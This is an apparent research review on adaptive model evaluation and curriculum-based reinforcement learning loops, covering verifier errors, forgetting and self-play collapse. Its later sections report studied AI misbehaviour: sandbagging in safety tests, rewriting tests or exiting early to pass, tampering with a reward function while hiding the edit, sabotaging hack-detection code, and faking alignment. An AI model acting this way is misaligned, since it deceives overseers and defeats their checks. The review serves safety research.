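| Result | Next question |
|---|---|
| Tie, with two good answers | Deeper and wider |
| Tie, with two poor answers | Back to an earlier page, for an easier question |
| Narrow win, and the loser identified the wrong subject | Deeper |
| Narrow win, and the loser left out facts | Wider |
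| Narrow win, and the loser made both mistakes or neither | Deeper and wider |

A match ends after a decisive win, a large enough lead or the maximum number of rounds. Closely matched agents usually need more rounds, so the system runs most of its rounds on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

Gao and colleagues ranked six agents and compared the result with Search Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind votes. The two rankings differed only in the order of the bottom two agents, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. However, five of the six agents had Search Arena scores within 17 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, the best of those five would beat the worst in only about 52% of comparisons, so the human ranking is uncertain and the close match may be partly luck.

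The correlation was 0.77 after the first round of each match and 0.94 after the second. The follow-up questions clearly helped, but the study doesn't include extra rounds at the original difficulty, so some of the improvement may have come from asking more questions.

Two experts reviewed 64 rounds and found that 91% of the questions had the intended structure and 89% of the checklists were factually correct. Their verdicts closely matched the examiner's. On a sample of 50 matches, GPT-5.2 agreed with the examiner 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 89% of the time, which makes it less likely that the results depend on Gemini's preferences. But errors in about 11% of the checklists could cause an agent to lose a round even if it finds the right answer.

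### Can models be compared after different tests?

The main objection to all these methods is that each model takes a different test. If the questions adapt well, weak and strong models both get about half of them right, so the share of correct answers is almost useless for comparing them.

Evaluators can use item response theory to compare the estimated abilities of models that answered different questions. A model that gets half of a set of hard questions right receives a higher estimate than one that gets half of a set of easy questions right. This works only if the difficulty ratings apply to both models. Suppose an algebra question and a history question have the same rating because they were equally hard for earlier models. For a new model that is unusually good at algebra, the algebra question is easier than its rating indicates, so the model's estimated ability will depend on which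 of the two questions it gets.

*Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that estimated ability is a quantity defined by the statistical model, and that people can easily mistake it for accuracy. In Spagliardi and colleagues' results, models that responded safely 95.7% and 99.9% of the time could be nearly five ability units apart, although they differed by only about four unsafe responses per hundred questions.

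New questions must be calibrated before they can go on the same scale as existing ones. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, do this with a fixed group of nine reference models. Each reference model attempts a common core of *anchor questions* 40 times per question, which sets the difficulty scale. A new model first answers some of the anchors. If they are all too easy or too hard, a search program writes questions that the new model answers correctly about half the time. The reference models then attempt those questions too, which places them on the original scale.

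This works less well for a model far stronger than the reference group. Suppose the model is four units above the best reference model and has a 50% chance of answering a new question correctly. Under the formula, the best reference model would succeed only 1.8% of the time and would have a 48% chance of failing all 40 attempts. If all nine models fail every attempt, evaluators can tell that the question is very hard but not how hard. The reference group therefore needs stronger models as the models being tested improve.

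Other evaluations keep part of the test the same for every model. *JudgeAgent* starts with benchmark questions, and every match in *DR-Arena* uses the same 30 trees of web pages, although the follow-up questions differ. Spagliardi and colleagues fix the whole test, giving all models the same small set of questions. This saved 80% to 99.8% of the cost, nearly as much as adaptive testing. A fixed subset may therefore be better when a good pool of questions already exists. It makes comparison simple, and all the questions can run at once, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

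*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, recommends keeping complete logs of adaptive tests. A log of every question, answer and score lets other researchers check why one model's test became harder than another's. They can also recalculate the results with better difficulty ratings, though this doesn't make the two tests equally hard. Logs matter even more for *DR-Arena*, because the web changes and an exact rerun may be impossible.

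### When a score triggers a closer look

Developers use thresholds in safety testing to decide what to examine more closely. They can't run months of expert studies on every new model, so they start with quick automated tests. The follow-up may be a different kind of study, such as a laboratory experiment, instead of a harder version of the same questions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a process for choosing follow-up tests on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Every model it covers goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached that level, or recommend a "deep dive", which can include attacks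 by human experts, outside evaluations and experiments in a biology laboratory.

The framework has two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase existing risks and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

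In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that internal tests of Astra, an upcoming model, had indicated significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Based on both the test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it acted on that possibility without waiting for proof.

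In safety testing, the threshold for a closer look should be low, because missing a dangerous model is worse than investigating a harmless one. In training, by contrast, the trainer wants strong evidence before setting harder tasks, because promoting a policy too early usually wastes some compute. Suppose five of 100 models have a dangerous capability. A low safety threshold might flag all five along with 20 harmless ones, while a high threshold might flag four of the five and only two harmless ones. The high threshold avoids 18 unnecessary investigations but misses one dangerous model.

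Safety testing also gives a model an incentive to score badly, since a low score helps it avoid further scrutiny, whereas a policy in training gets harder tasks by scoring well. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing versions of the model that almost never refuse, with the best available tools. For sandbagging, it suggests finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on that ability.

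If the automated tests in the first stage measure the wrong thing, a dangerous model may never trigger the follow-up study that would reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this risk as a reason for deep dives, which also check that the automated tests measure the right things. That check works best if experts sometimes study models with low scores, because studying only flagged models can reveal false alarms but not dangerous models that the tests missed.

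### Why a test shouldn't also choose the training tasks

Once developers use an evaluation's results to improve a model, the evaluation no longer independently measures how good the model is, even if they never train on its questions.

Suppose a model has mastered 120 of 200 skills, or 60%. A test covers 20 of the skills, and the model passes on 12 of them. The developer then generates training tasks for the eight it failed and trains the model until it has mastered them. The model now scores 100% on a second test that covers the same 20 skills with new questions. But if the training didn't help with other skills, it has mastered only 128 of the 200, or 64%. The 20 skills were a fair sample of the model's skills before training, but not afterwards, because the developer used the test results to choose what to train.

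Using a test only to choose between versions of a model causes a milder problem, the same selection bias that affects promotion scores. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 70%, and each answers a different set of 200 questions. The highest score will be about 75% on average, purely by chance. The developer may lose nothing by choosing the version with that score, but should not report 75% as its success rate.

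The promotion score in a training loop is an even weaker measure of overall ability, because it drops whenever the tasks get harder. The level a policy has reached is a better measure of progress than the score, but only on the kinds of task the loop trained it on.

An independent measure needs tasks whose results never influence training. New problems from the same generators are enough to show whether the policy has memorized answers, but measuring broader ability requires kinds of task that the loop has never used, such as the 50 environments that Zeng and colleagues set aside. If a developer builds training tasks to fix weaknesses found in those environments, those environments become part of the training loop, and the next measurement needs new ones. An independent measure may also need a different grader, because a policy can learn to exploit the one that scored its training.

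## Why do these loops stall, forget or collapse?

A loop can fail even if the policy never exploits its grader. The difficulty may stop rising, or keep rising while the policy loses skills it had learned. A loop that writes its own tasks can also fill its training data with tasks from which the policy learns nothing.

### When the threshold is out of reach

If 12% of the tasks at a level have wrong answer keys, a policy that answers every task correctly will score 88%, because the verifier rejects its answers to the faulty tasks. It can't reach a 90% threshold by answering correctly, however long it trains.

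More generally, if a share f of the tasks have wrong keys, a policy with a true success rate of p has an average score of p(1 − f). To average 90%, it needs a true success rate of 0.9/(1 − f). That is about 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong, and 100% if 10% are wrong. Above 10%, the policy can average 90% only by learning some of the wrong answers. Unsolvable tasks lower the maximum score in the same way.

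If 12% of tasks are faulty, a perfect policy would still pass a check on 32 randomly chosen tasks about 45% of the time, because some samples contain few faulty tasks. It would pass a check on 1,000 tasks only about 3% of the time. Larger samples prevent lucky promotions but make this kind of stall more likely.

Error rates of this size are common. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. On the 500-problem MATH-500 test, one checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers. At that rate, a model that answered every problem correctly would score 89.6%, just short of the threshold. Answer keys can also contain errors, as do 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

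A low score can result from errors in the checker. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong on Big-Math problems and found that 38.5% were correct. At that rate, if a checker accepts 80 answers out of 100, about eight of the 20 it rejects are also correct, so the true success rate is about 88%.

The distribution of errors also matters. If 12% of the tasks in every environment are faulty, the model can't reach a 90% threshold in any of them. If the same number of faulty tasks are concentrated in a few environments, it gets stuck only in those. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a related finding. When verifiers consistently accepted certain wrong answers, training ended in anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors and not just their overall rate.

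Wrong answer keys can keep a model from being promoted to harder tasks even when they barely affect its learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced up to 30% of the correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, test performance stayed close to the level reached with clean keys. But with 30% of the keys wrong, a model that answered every task correctly would score only 70% in training, so a 90% threshold would keep it at the first level.

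Answer keys with more errors do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on entirely wrong answer keys did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Earlier work had reported almost no harm, but some of the answers it treated as wrong were correct. Real human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on tasks that require writing database queries.

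A target-rate rule doesn't get stuck this way. With 12% faulty tasks and a 50% target, it settles where the success rate on valid tasks is about 57%, so the tasks are only slightly easier than intended. A trainer who prefers a threshold can look at the results for each task. If the policy solves most tasks every time but never solves a few, those few may be faulty and are worth checking by hand. If it solves many tasks about half the time, it probably needs more training.

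### When the next level is too hard

Even with perfect answer keys, the gap in difficulty between two levels can be too large. Suppose a policy gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time. It solves two-step problems about 90% of the time and passes the threshold. Its initial success rate at the next level is 81% if those problems have four steps, but only 0.6% if they have 100. At 0.6%, only about 9% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups.

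*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a simplified language model that trains on problems of several lengths at once. If the ratio between one length and the next is small, the easier problems are still producing useful updates when the next length becomes learnable, and progress is steady. If the ratio is large, learning stops for a long time and then jumps.

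They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. The models improved steadily when the training mixture had closely spaced digit counts, but when the counts were widely spaced, the longer multiplications went unsolved for long periods, sometimes until training ended. None of these runs used a schedule, which fits Mordig and colleagues' finding that training in random order can work as well as going from easy to hard.

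The obvious remedy for a threshold loop is to add intermediate levels. Once the policy has mastered the level below, more practice there won't help much because nearly all of its attempts already succeed.

### Losing skills while the score rises

GRPO doesn't protect skills that the policy has mastered. Once the policy always solves a problem, that problem no longer contributes to training, but updates from other problems can still change how the policy answers it.

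In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested training problems that a model had solved on every attempt (usually eight). In 269 of 1,275 retests (21%), some of the new attempts failed. Some of these failures are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 90%, it has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts, and then a 57% chance of failing at least once in the next eight.

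Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Starting from the same saved model, they returned mastered problems to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. With a delay, the model solved fewer of those problems on all 16 attempts than it did with immediate review, and longer delays widened the gap.

One remedy, ReMind, puts a random quarter of newly mastered problems in a queue. Every fifth training step, problems from the front of the queue replace a tenth of the batch. Problems the policy still solves every time leave the queue, and the others go to the back. These reviews make up only about 2% of the training problems, but they raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. Raising the share to 4% or 10% brought no further gain.

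Total scores can hide large losses. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked each test problem's best success rate so far. The *gain* is the average rise from the starting rate to the best one, and the *loss* is the average fall from the best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss. These are their results, in percentage points, for an eight-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics:

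| Training | Gain | Loss | Net improvement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 34.4% |
| With replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 41.3% |

The best of several noisy measurements is partly due to luck, so the gains and losses are probably all somewhat overestimated. But luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two runs.

*Replay* here means saving correct answers from earlier in training and continuing to train the policy to reproduce them, with extra weight on problems that have recently been hard for it. Shen and colleagues tested replay on eight combinations of model and task. Single-attempt accuracy rose in seven and fell by 0.9 points in the other. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose in all eight.

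Forgetting can also cause a stall. On cryptarithms, puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit, standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8%, while replay reached 58.6%. With standard training, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 64 attempts was also 31.8%, so the policy always solved some puzzles and never solved the rest. This left GRPO with nothing to learn from.

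The measured loss in that run was only 0.2 points, which seems to contradict the researchers' explanation that forgetting caused the stall. Forgetting could still have caused it if the policy mainly forgot puzzles that it had solved only occasionally. Forgetting those would barely change the average, but it would remove the successes the policy needed to keep learning.

ReMind makes new attempts, so it can repair a skill only if some of them succeed. An advantage of saving old answers is that the policy can still learn from them to solve a problem when all its new attempts fail.

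### Forgetting earlier levels

All these experiments used a fixed set of problems, so a model could still see old problems again. A loop that drops its easy levels after the model moves up to harder ones removes that possibility.

Zhu and colleagues found that their small model did worse overall with staged training than with an even mixture of tasks, whether the stages ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy. In both cases, the model did best on the tasks it had practised most recently. When the researchers made 20% of each later stage a review of earlier tasks, the model improved mainly on the easier levels. Review therefore seems to preserve old skills more than it helps with new ones, although they trained only one model for each schedule.

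*Forge* (2026), a method for training models on optimization problems, goes through the easy, medium and hard levels several times, with new problems each time. A loop could instead stay at the current level and occasionally retest old ones. For example, it could generate 20 new problems from an old level and resume training there if the policy solves fewer than 17. If the success rate has fallen to 80%, each retest has a 59% chance of detecting it. If the rate is still 95%, the chance of a false alarm is under 2%.

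Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that tasks kept for review from early rounds may become too easy to be worth repeating. They propose regularly rechecking how uncertain the model is about each task and removing those it has fully mastered.

### What happens without an admission check

When a model writes its own tasks, a bad task can both teach the solver something wrong and encourage the proposer to write more like it. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correct rewards or an admission check does more to prevent this. One language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, served as both proposer and solver.

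Their coding task is like Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. Their second task works the same way but uses a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, such as addition and maximum. Every valid expression in this language evaluates to exactly one whole number.

The experiment varied three parts of the loop:

- **Solver's reward.** The solver gets either 1 for matching the interpreter's output, or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
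- **Proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The answer that counts as correct is either the interpreter's output or the one the proposer claimed.
- **Admission check.** For coding, the program must run and give the same output twice. Without the check, every response in a readable format becomes a task.

The experiments covered seven of the eight possible combinations on each task. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the artificial language.

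| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Admission check | Coding | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Yes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Yes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | No | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Interpreter | No | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | No | 0.002 | 0.38 |
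| Proposer's claim | Agreement | No | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding, the model learned in every run with the check, even the one in which neither reward used the interpreter. Every run without the check ended far below its starting accuracy. The same difference appeared on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

#### Why agreement pays most on bad tasks

A program that prints a collection of items in an order that changes from run to run has no single correct output. But if the solver gives the same order in all 16 attempts, each attempt gets the full reward of 1. On a clear but difficult program, ten attempts might find the correct output while the other six each make a different mistake. Each correct answer then gets 10/16, each wrong one gets 1/16, and the average reward is only 0.41.

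The solver can therefore get a higher reward on the bad task. Once all its attempts agree, the reward no longer pushes it towards the right answer. In the coding runs that used the agreement reward without a check, the solver's attempts agreed on nearly every task after about 200 steps, and nearly all its answers were wrong.

#### Why the two tasks gave different results

The coding runs still failed even though the solver was rewarded for matching the interpreter's output. Without the check, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how the computer displays decimals. The interpreter's recorded output was then only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that interpreted the program correctly could still get no reward.

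The artificial language can't produce ambiguous programs. The two unchecked runs that rewarded matching the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy, at 0.50 and 0.58. In the two that rewarded agreement, accuracy still fell, to 0.38 and 0.18, so ambiguity can't be the only cause of collapse.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the check is redundant here if the solver's reward uses the interpreter, because the language rules out ambiguous tasks. But the two runs without the check didn't clearly learn anything, while the runs with it reached 0.60 to 0.63. The test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04 and it is uncertain whether the check helped.

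Among the unchecked coding runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer used the interpreter collapsed faster, which the researchers call a paradox. They suggest that the proposer's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. But on the artificial language, the corresponding run finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, so a better-informed proposer isn't always worse.

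The proposer's reward may have made the unchecked runs worse. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always fails. The formula in this experiment gives the maximum reward for such a task, even if the task is impossible. The results therefore don't show how badly a loop with Absolute Zero's reward would do without a check.

#### Loosening the check gradually

In the coding loop where neither reward used the interpreter, Pu and colleagues then admitted some of the tasks that had failed the check. Accuracy was 0.674 with the strict check, 0.668 with 5% of the failed tasks admitted and 0.651 with 20%, but it fell to 0.004 with 40%.

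A trainer could have seen signs of trouble in the training data well before the collapse by comparing the solver's agreement reward with its true accuracy. The gap between them rose from 0.16 with the strict check to 0.44 when 5% of failed tasks got through.

The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on how many proposed tasks fail, as well as on these percentages. If half of the proposals fail and 40% of those get through, 29% of the admitted tasks are bad. If three quarters fail, the share is 55%. So as the proposer gets worse, bad tasks make up more of the training data, even if the same percentage of them get through. A fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback, which may be why models can tolerate 30% wrong answer keys in one.

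In another run, the researchers kept the check strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of failed tasks through. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the check stayed strict throughout. But letting 5% through from the start had done almost no harm, so variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

#### What a check can't do

The strict check kept training stable but didn't keep it from stalling. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. In the best coding run, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. Loosening the check didn't help. The researchers attribute the shortage of accepted tasks to the proposer's inability to keep writing new problems of suitable difficulty.

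*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same distinction between valid tasks and useful ones. A check that takes little compute can confirm that a program runs, or that a deliberately inserted bug makes a previously successful test fail. The solver has to attempt the task to show whether it will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Checking each task separately also doesn't show whether the proposer keeps writing the same one.

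### Different questions, same skill

Finding how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total requires the same two equations as finding how many motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The wording is different, but the answer to both is six of the first and four of the second.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's proposer increasingly repeats itself. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so the proposer can reuse a method with new wording or return to a question from an earlier round. GPT-4o judged 71% of the proposer's questions to be equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84% by the end, even though the proposer was incurring a smaller repetition penalty.

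R-Diverse compares the methods instead of the words. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, replacing words such as "rabbits" with neutral names like x. A second model converts the function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions have similar lists. The loop then compares each new question with the others in its batch and with all the useful questions from earlier rounds. The penalty for repeating earlier rounds is:

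penalty = 0.5 × (highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average similarity − 0.25)

A negative bracket counts as zero. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 has a penalty of 0.25, which cancels half of the largest possible reward for difficulty. The highest similarity term penalizes near-copies, while the average term penalizes questions from areas the proposer has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

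With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting level of 42.6. R-Diverse kept improving and reached 52.6. With an eight-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored 53.1 after five rounds and R-Diverse scored 56.5.

R-Zero's labels also become less accurate from round to round, so repetition may not be the only reason for its decline. But R-Diverse also takes its labels from the solver's majority vote, and it didn't decline. Removing both its comparison with earlier rounds and its review of old questions lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points. Going back to comparing words lowered it by 2.1 points. Even the full version of R-Diverse only reduced repetition. GPT-4o still classified 53% of its questions in the last round as repeats.

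### Rewarding neglected topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured how much topic variety was lost. The method, Prism, groups about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 clusters by similarity, then assigns each new question to the nearest cluster. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters. After R-Zero's training, they fell into 65, and one cluster had 951 questions. Almost all of these asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with slightly different polynomials.

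Prism gives the proposer more reward for questions in neglected clusters:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−recent questions in the cluster / average per cluster))

The difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and zero below 50% or above 90%. At the ideal difficulty, a question earns 6 in an unused cluster, 2.8 in an average cluster, and about 1.03 in a cluster with five times the average number of questions. An unusual topic doesn't make up for a question being much too easy or too hard, because the difficulty score is then zero. The counts carry over between rounds, so returning to a heavily used topic in a later round still earns less.

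Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, and its solver scored higher than R-Zero's on all seven mathematics benchmarks. Its lead was 4.0 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 1.4 points on MATH-500, about seven of the 500 problems. Prism's extra calculations added only 1.7% to the training time.

The gain depends on how strongly the loop rewards neglected topics. The MATH-500 score was 78.3% with a weight of 1 and 78.8% with a weight of 8, instead of the chosen 5, and both scores are below R-Zero's 79.6%. Comparing weights on the same benchmark used to report the gain also tends to inflate the chosen weight's score. As Mishra acknowledges, the number of clusters is not independent evidence of variety, because Prism rewards the proposer for spreading its questions over those same clusters. GPT-4o's judgements in *R-Diverse* don't have this problem.

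Outside material can also add variety. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 queries with or without human-written examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of query they produced. Without examples, the best model produced an estimated 12.0 kinds. Prompting with a whole dataset of examples raised the estimate to 29.1. A more varied set of queries isn't necessarily more useful for training, though.

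### What a rising difficulty level can hide

A stall is easy to notice because the level stops rising, but the other failures can continue through one promotion after another. None of the collapse experiments used a promotion threshold, but their results show what one could miss:

| Failure | What the difficulty level may do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks, or too large a step | Stop rising | Success rates for individual tasks |
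| Forgetting | Keep rising | New problems from earlier levels |
| Agreement on wrong answers | Keep rising | Answers from a trusted source |
| Repetitive tasks | Keep rising | The number of distinct skills or topics |

The worst case is agreement on wrong answers. If the loop used agreement as its score, the average would approach 100% as true accuracy approached zero, and the policy would pass a 90% threshold and move to harder tasks because it had collapsed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) trace such self-confirming loops to weak feedback, the weakest being a model's assessment of itself.

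A loop can also repeat the same kind of task unnoticed, even when the difficulty is well chosen. A proposer could keep the solver at a 50% success rate by writing harder and harder polynomial questions. The difficulty level would rise, but the solver would be learning only one kind of mathematics.

A separate test helps only if averaging doesn't hide the failure. When Pu and colleagues let 40% of the failed tasks through, accuracy at predicting program outputs fell to 0.004, but the average over a wider mixture of tests rose slightly, from 0.313 before training to 0.329.

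## What if the model passes by cheating?

A model can reach a promotion threshold without learning to do the tasks, even when the tasks are valid and the answer keys are correct. It can do this by *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In programming, for example, a model might rewrite the tests so that they accept any answer. In an ordinary training run, the model then cheats on the tasks it already has. A threshold loop also moves it on to harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed less often and cheating is the easiest way to earn a reward.

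### How a shortcut earns a promotion

Suppose a policy solves 60% of the tasks at a level and uses a shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts on three quarters of the rest. The shortcut adds 30 percentage points (three quarters of 40), so the policy scores 90% and passes a 90% threshold.

If h is the honest success rate and s is the share of the remaining tasks on which the shortcut works, then

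score = h + (1 − h) × s

The harder levels might look like this if the shortcut keeps working on three quarters of the tasks the policy can't solve:

| Honest success rate | Added by the shortcut | Score | Share of passes due to the shortcut | s needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 points | 90% | 33% | 75% |
| 20% | 60 points | 80% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 71 points | 76% | 93% | 89.5% |
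| 0% | 75 points | 75% | 100% | 90% |

After the first promotion, the score drops to 80%, and the policy has to raise it to move up again. It could learn to solve 60% of the harder tasks without the shortcut, or it could raise the shortcut's success rate from 75% to 87.5%. The second is probably much easier. Once the shortcut works 90% of the time, the policy can pass every remaining level without solving any tasks.

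A rule that can lower the difficulty doesn't fix this, because the score can never fall below the shortcut's success rate. If the shortcut works 75% of the time, a rule that targets a 50% success rate will keep raising the difficulty until it reaches the maximum. A rule that lowers the difficulty when the score drops below 70% will never be triggered.

GRPO reinforces shortcuts more strongly on hard tasks. If k of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). On an easy task with 14 successes, a successful attempt that used the shortcut gets an advantage of 0.38. On a hard task where the only success uses the shortcut, that attempt gets 3.9, about ten times as much.

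*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated in ways such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. A loop with a 40% threshold would have given harder tasks to a model with these average results, even though its success rate without cheating was well below 40%.

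### Does the order of tasks affect cheating?

If models cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution, raising the difficulty too early should produce more cheating. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw some signs of such cheating in *Countdown-Code*. They turned the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it can make the test accept everything or replace the target number with one it can reach. When the researchers collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, it occasionally cheated in these ways after failing to find a correct answer.

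Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied task order more directly, in 325 training runs on programming problems with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each run had one of two loopholes. In the first, the instructions name a function that will test the solution but don't show it, so the model can write its own, more lenient version. In the second, the model sees a few example tests and can write code that returns the expected answers for just those examples. They recorded the *onset* of reward hacking, the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its rollouts.

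The model started cheating earlier when it trained on easy problems first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the cheating ones. The orders in this experiment were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how a threshold would have affected when cheating began. A threshold could help by delaying the hard problems until the policy is ready for them, but only if cheating doesn't inflate the score.

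In some of the runs, allowing more attempts at each problem also made the policy start cheating earlier. If a policy finds a shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Larger groups make estimates of the success rate more reliable, as shown in the calculations for promotion checks, but they also let the policy find rare loopholes sooner.

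Deng and colleagues built a simulator that uses a few smaller training runs to predict when cheating will take over, and used it to choose four new task orders. With these orders, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones. Before that point, the models also produced correct, honest solutions slightly more often. The delay doesn't remove the loophole, but it gives a trainer more time to repair it or stop the run.

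*Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, reports that its model, trained on a staged curriculum, had reward-hacking rates 2.5% to 4.7% lower than two other models on four image-and-text benchmarks. However, the study counted any correct answer with clearly faulty reasoning as reward hacking, which is a much broader definition. The models also differed in more than their curricula, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of task order.

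### A curriculum of loopholes

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns minor forms of cheating goes on to more serious ones. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 on a series of tasks with loopholes. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views. In later tasks, it could earn a reward by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

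The final test gave the model access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward. The model had never trained on this task. In 32,768 attempts, it changed its reward 45 times, and in seven of those it also edited the code's tests in a way that would hide the change. A version trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts.

The rate after the full series was therefore only 0.14%, about one attempt in 730. But reinforcement learning can amplify rare behaviour that earns a reward. At that rate, a loop with 384 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, as in some of Zeng and colleagues' runs, would produce about eight such attempts per step.

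Earlier stages of the series also made the model more likely to exploit the loopholes in later ones. Retraining the model not to exploit the early loopholes made it tamper with its reward less often but did not stop it completely. Adding training in harmless behaviour to the series didn't prevent tampering either. This suggests that closing an early loophole in a promotion loop may not undo what the model has already learned from it.

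The experiment was deliberately artificial. The researchers built tasks that made cheating unusually easy and rewarding, fixed the order of the tasks in advance, and used a model that is now several generations old. They presented the result as evidence that this kind of generalization can happen, not as an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

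In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about possible hacks, for example by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. One hack made the test program exit early with the success code, before it could report any failures.

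The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began behaving badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be well behaved in about half of its responses.

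The researchers tested several remedies. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacks and using a wider variety of situations in safety training both worked. A third effective remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable. This reduced the misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

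Inoculation prompting may therefore make a cheating model less dangerous, but it doesn't make the promotion rule more reliable. A policy that cheats on 99% of its tasks will pass almost any threshold, whatever it has learned about when cheating is acceptable, so the loop still needs a score that cheating can't raise.

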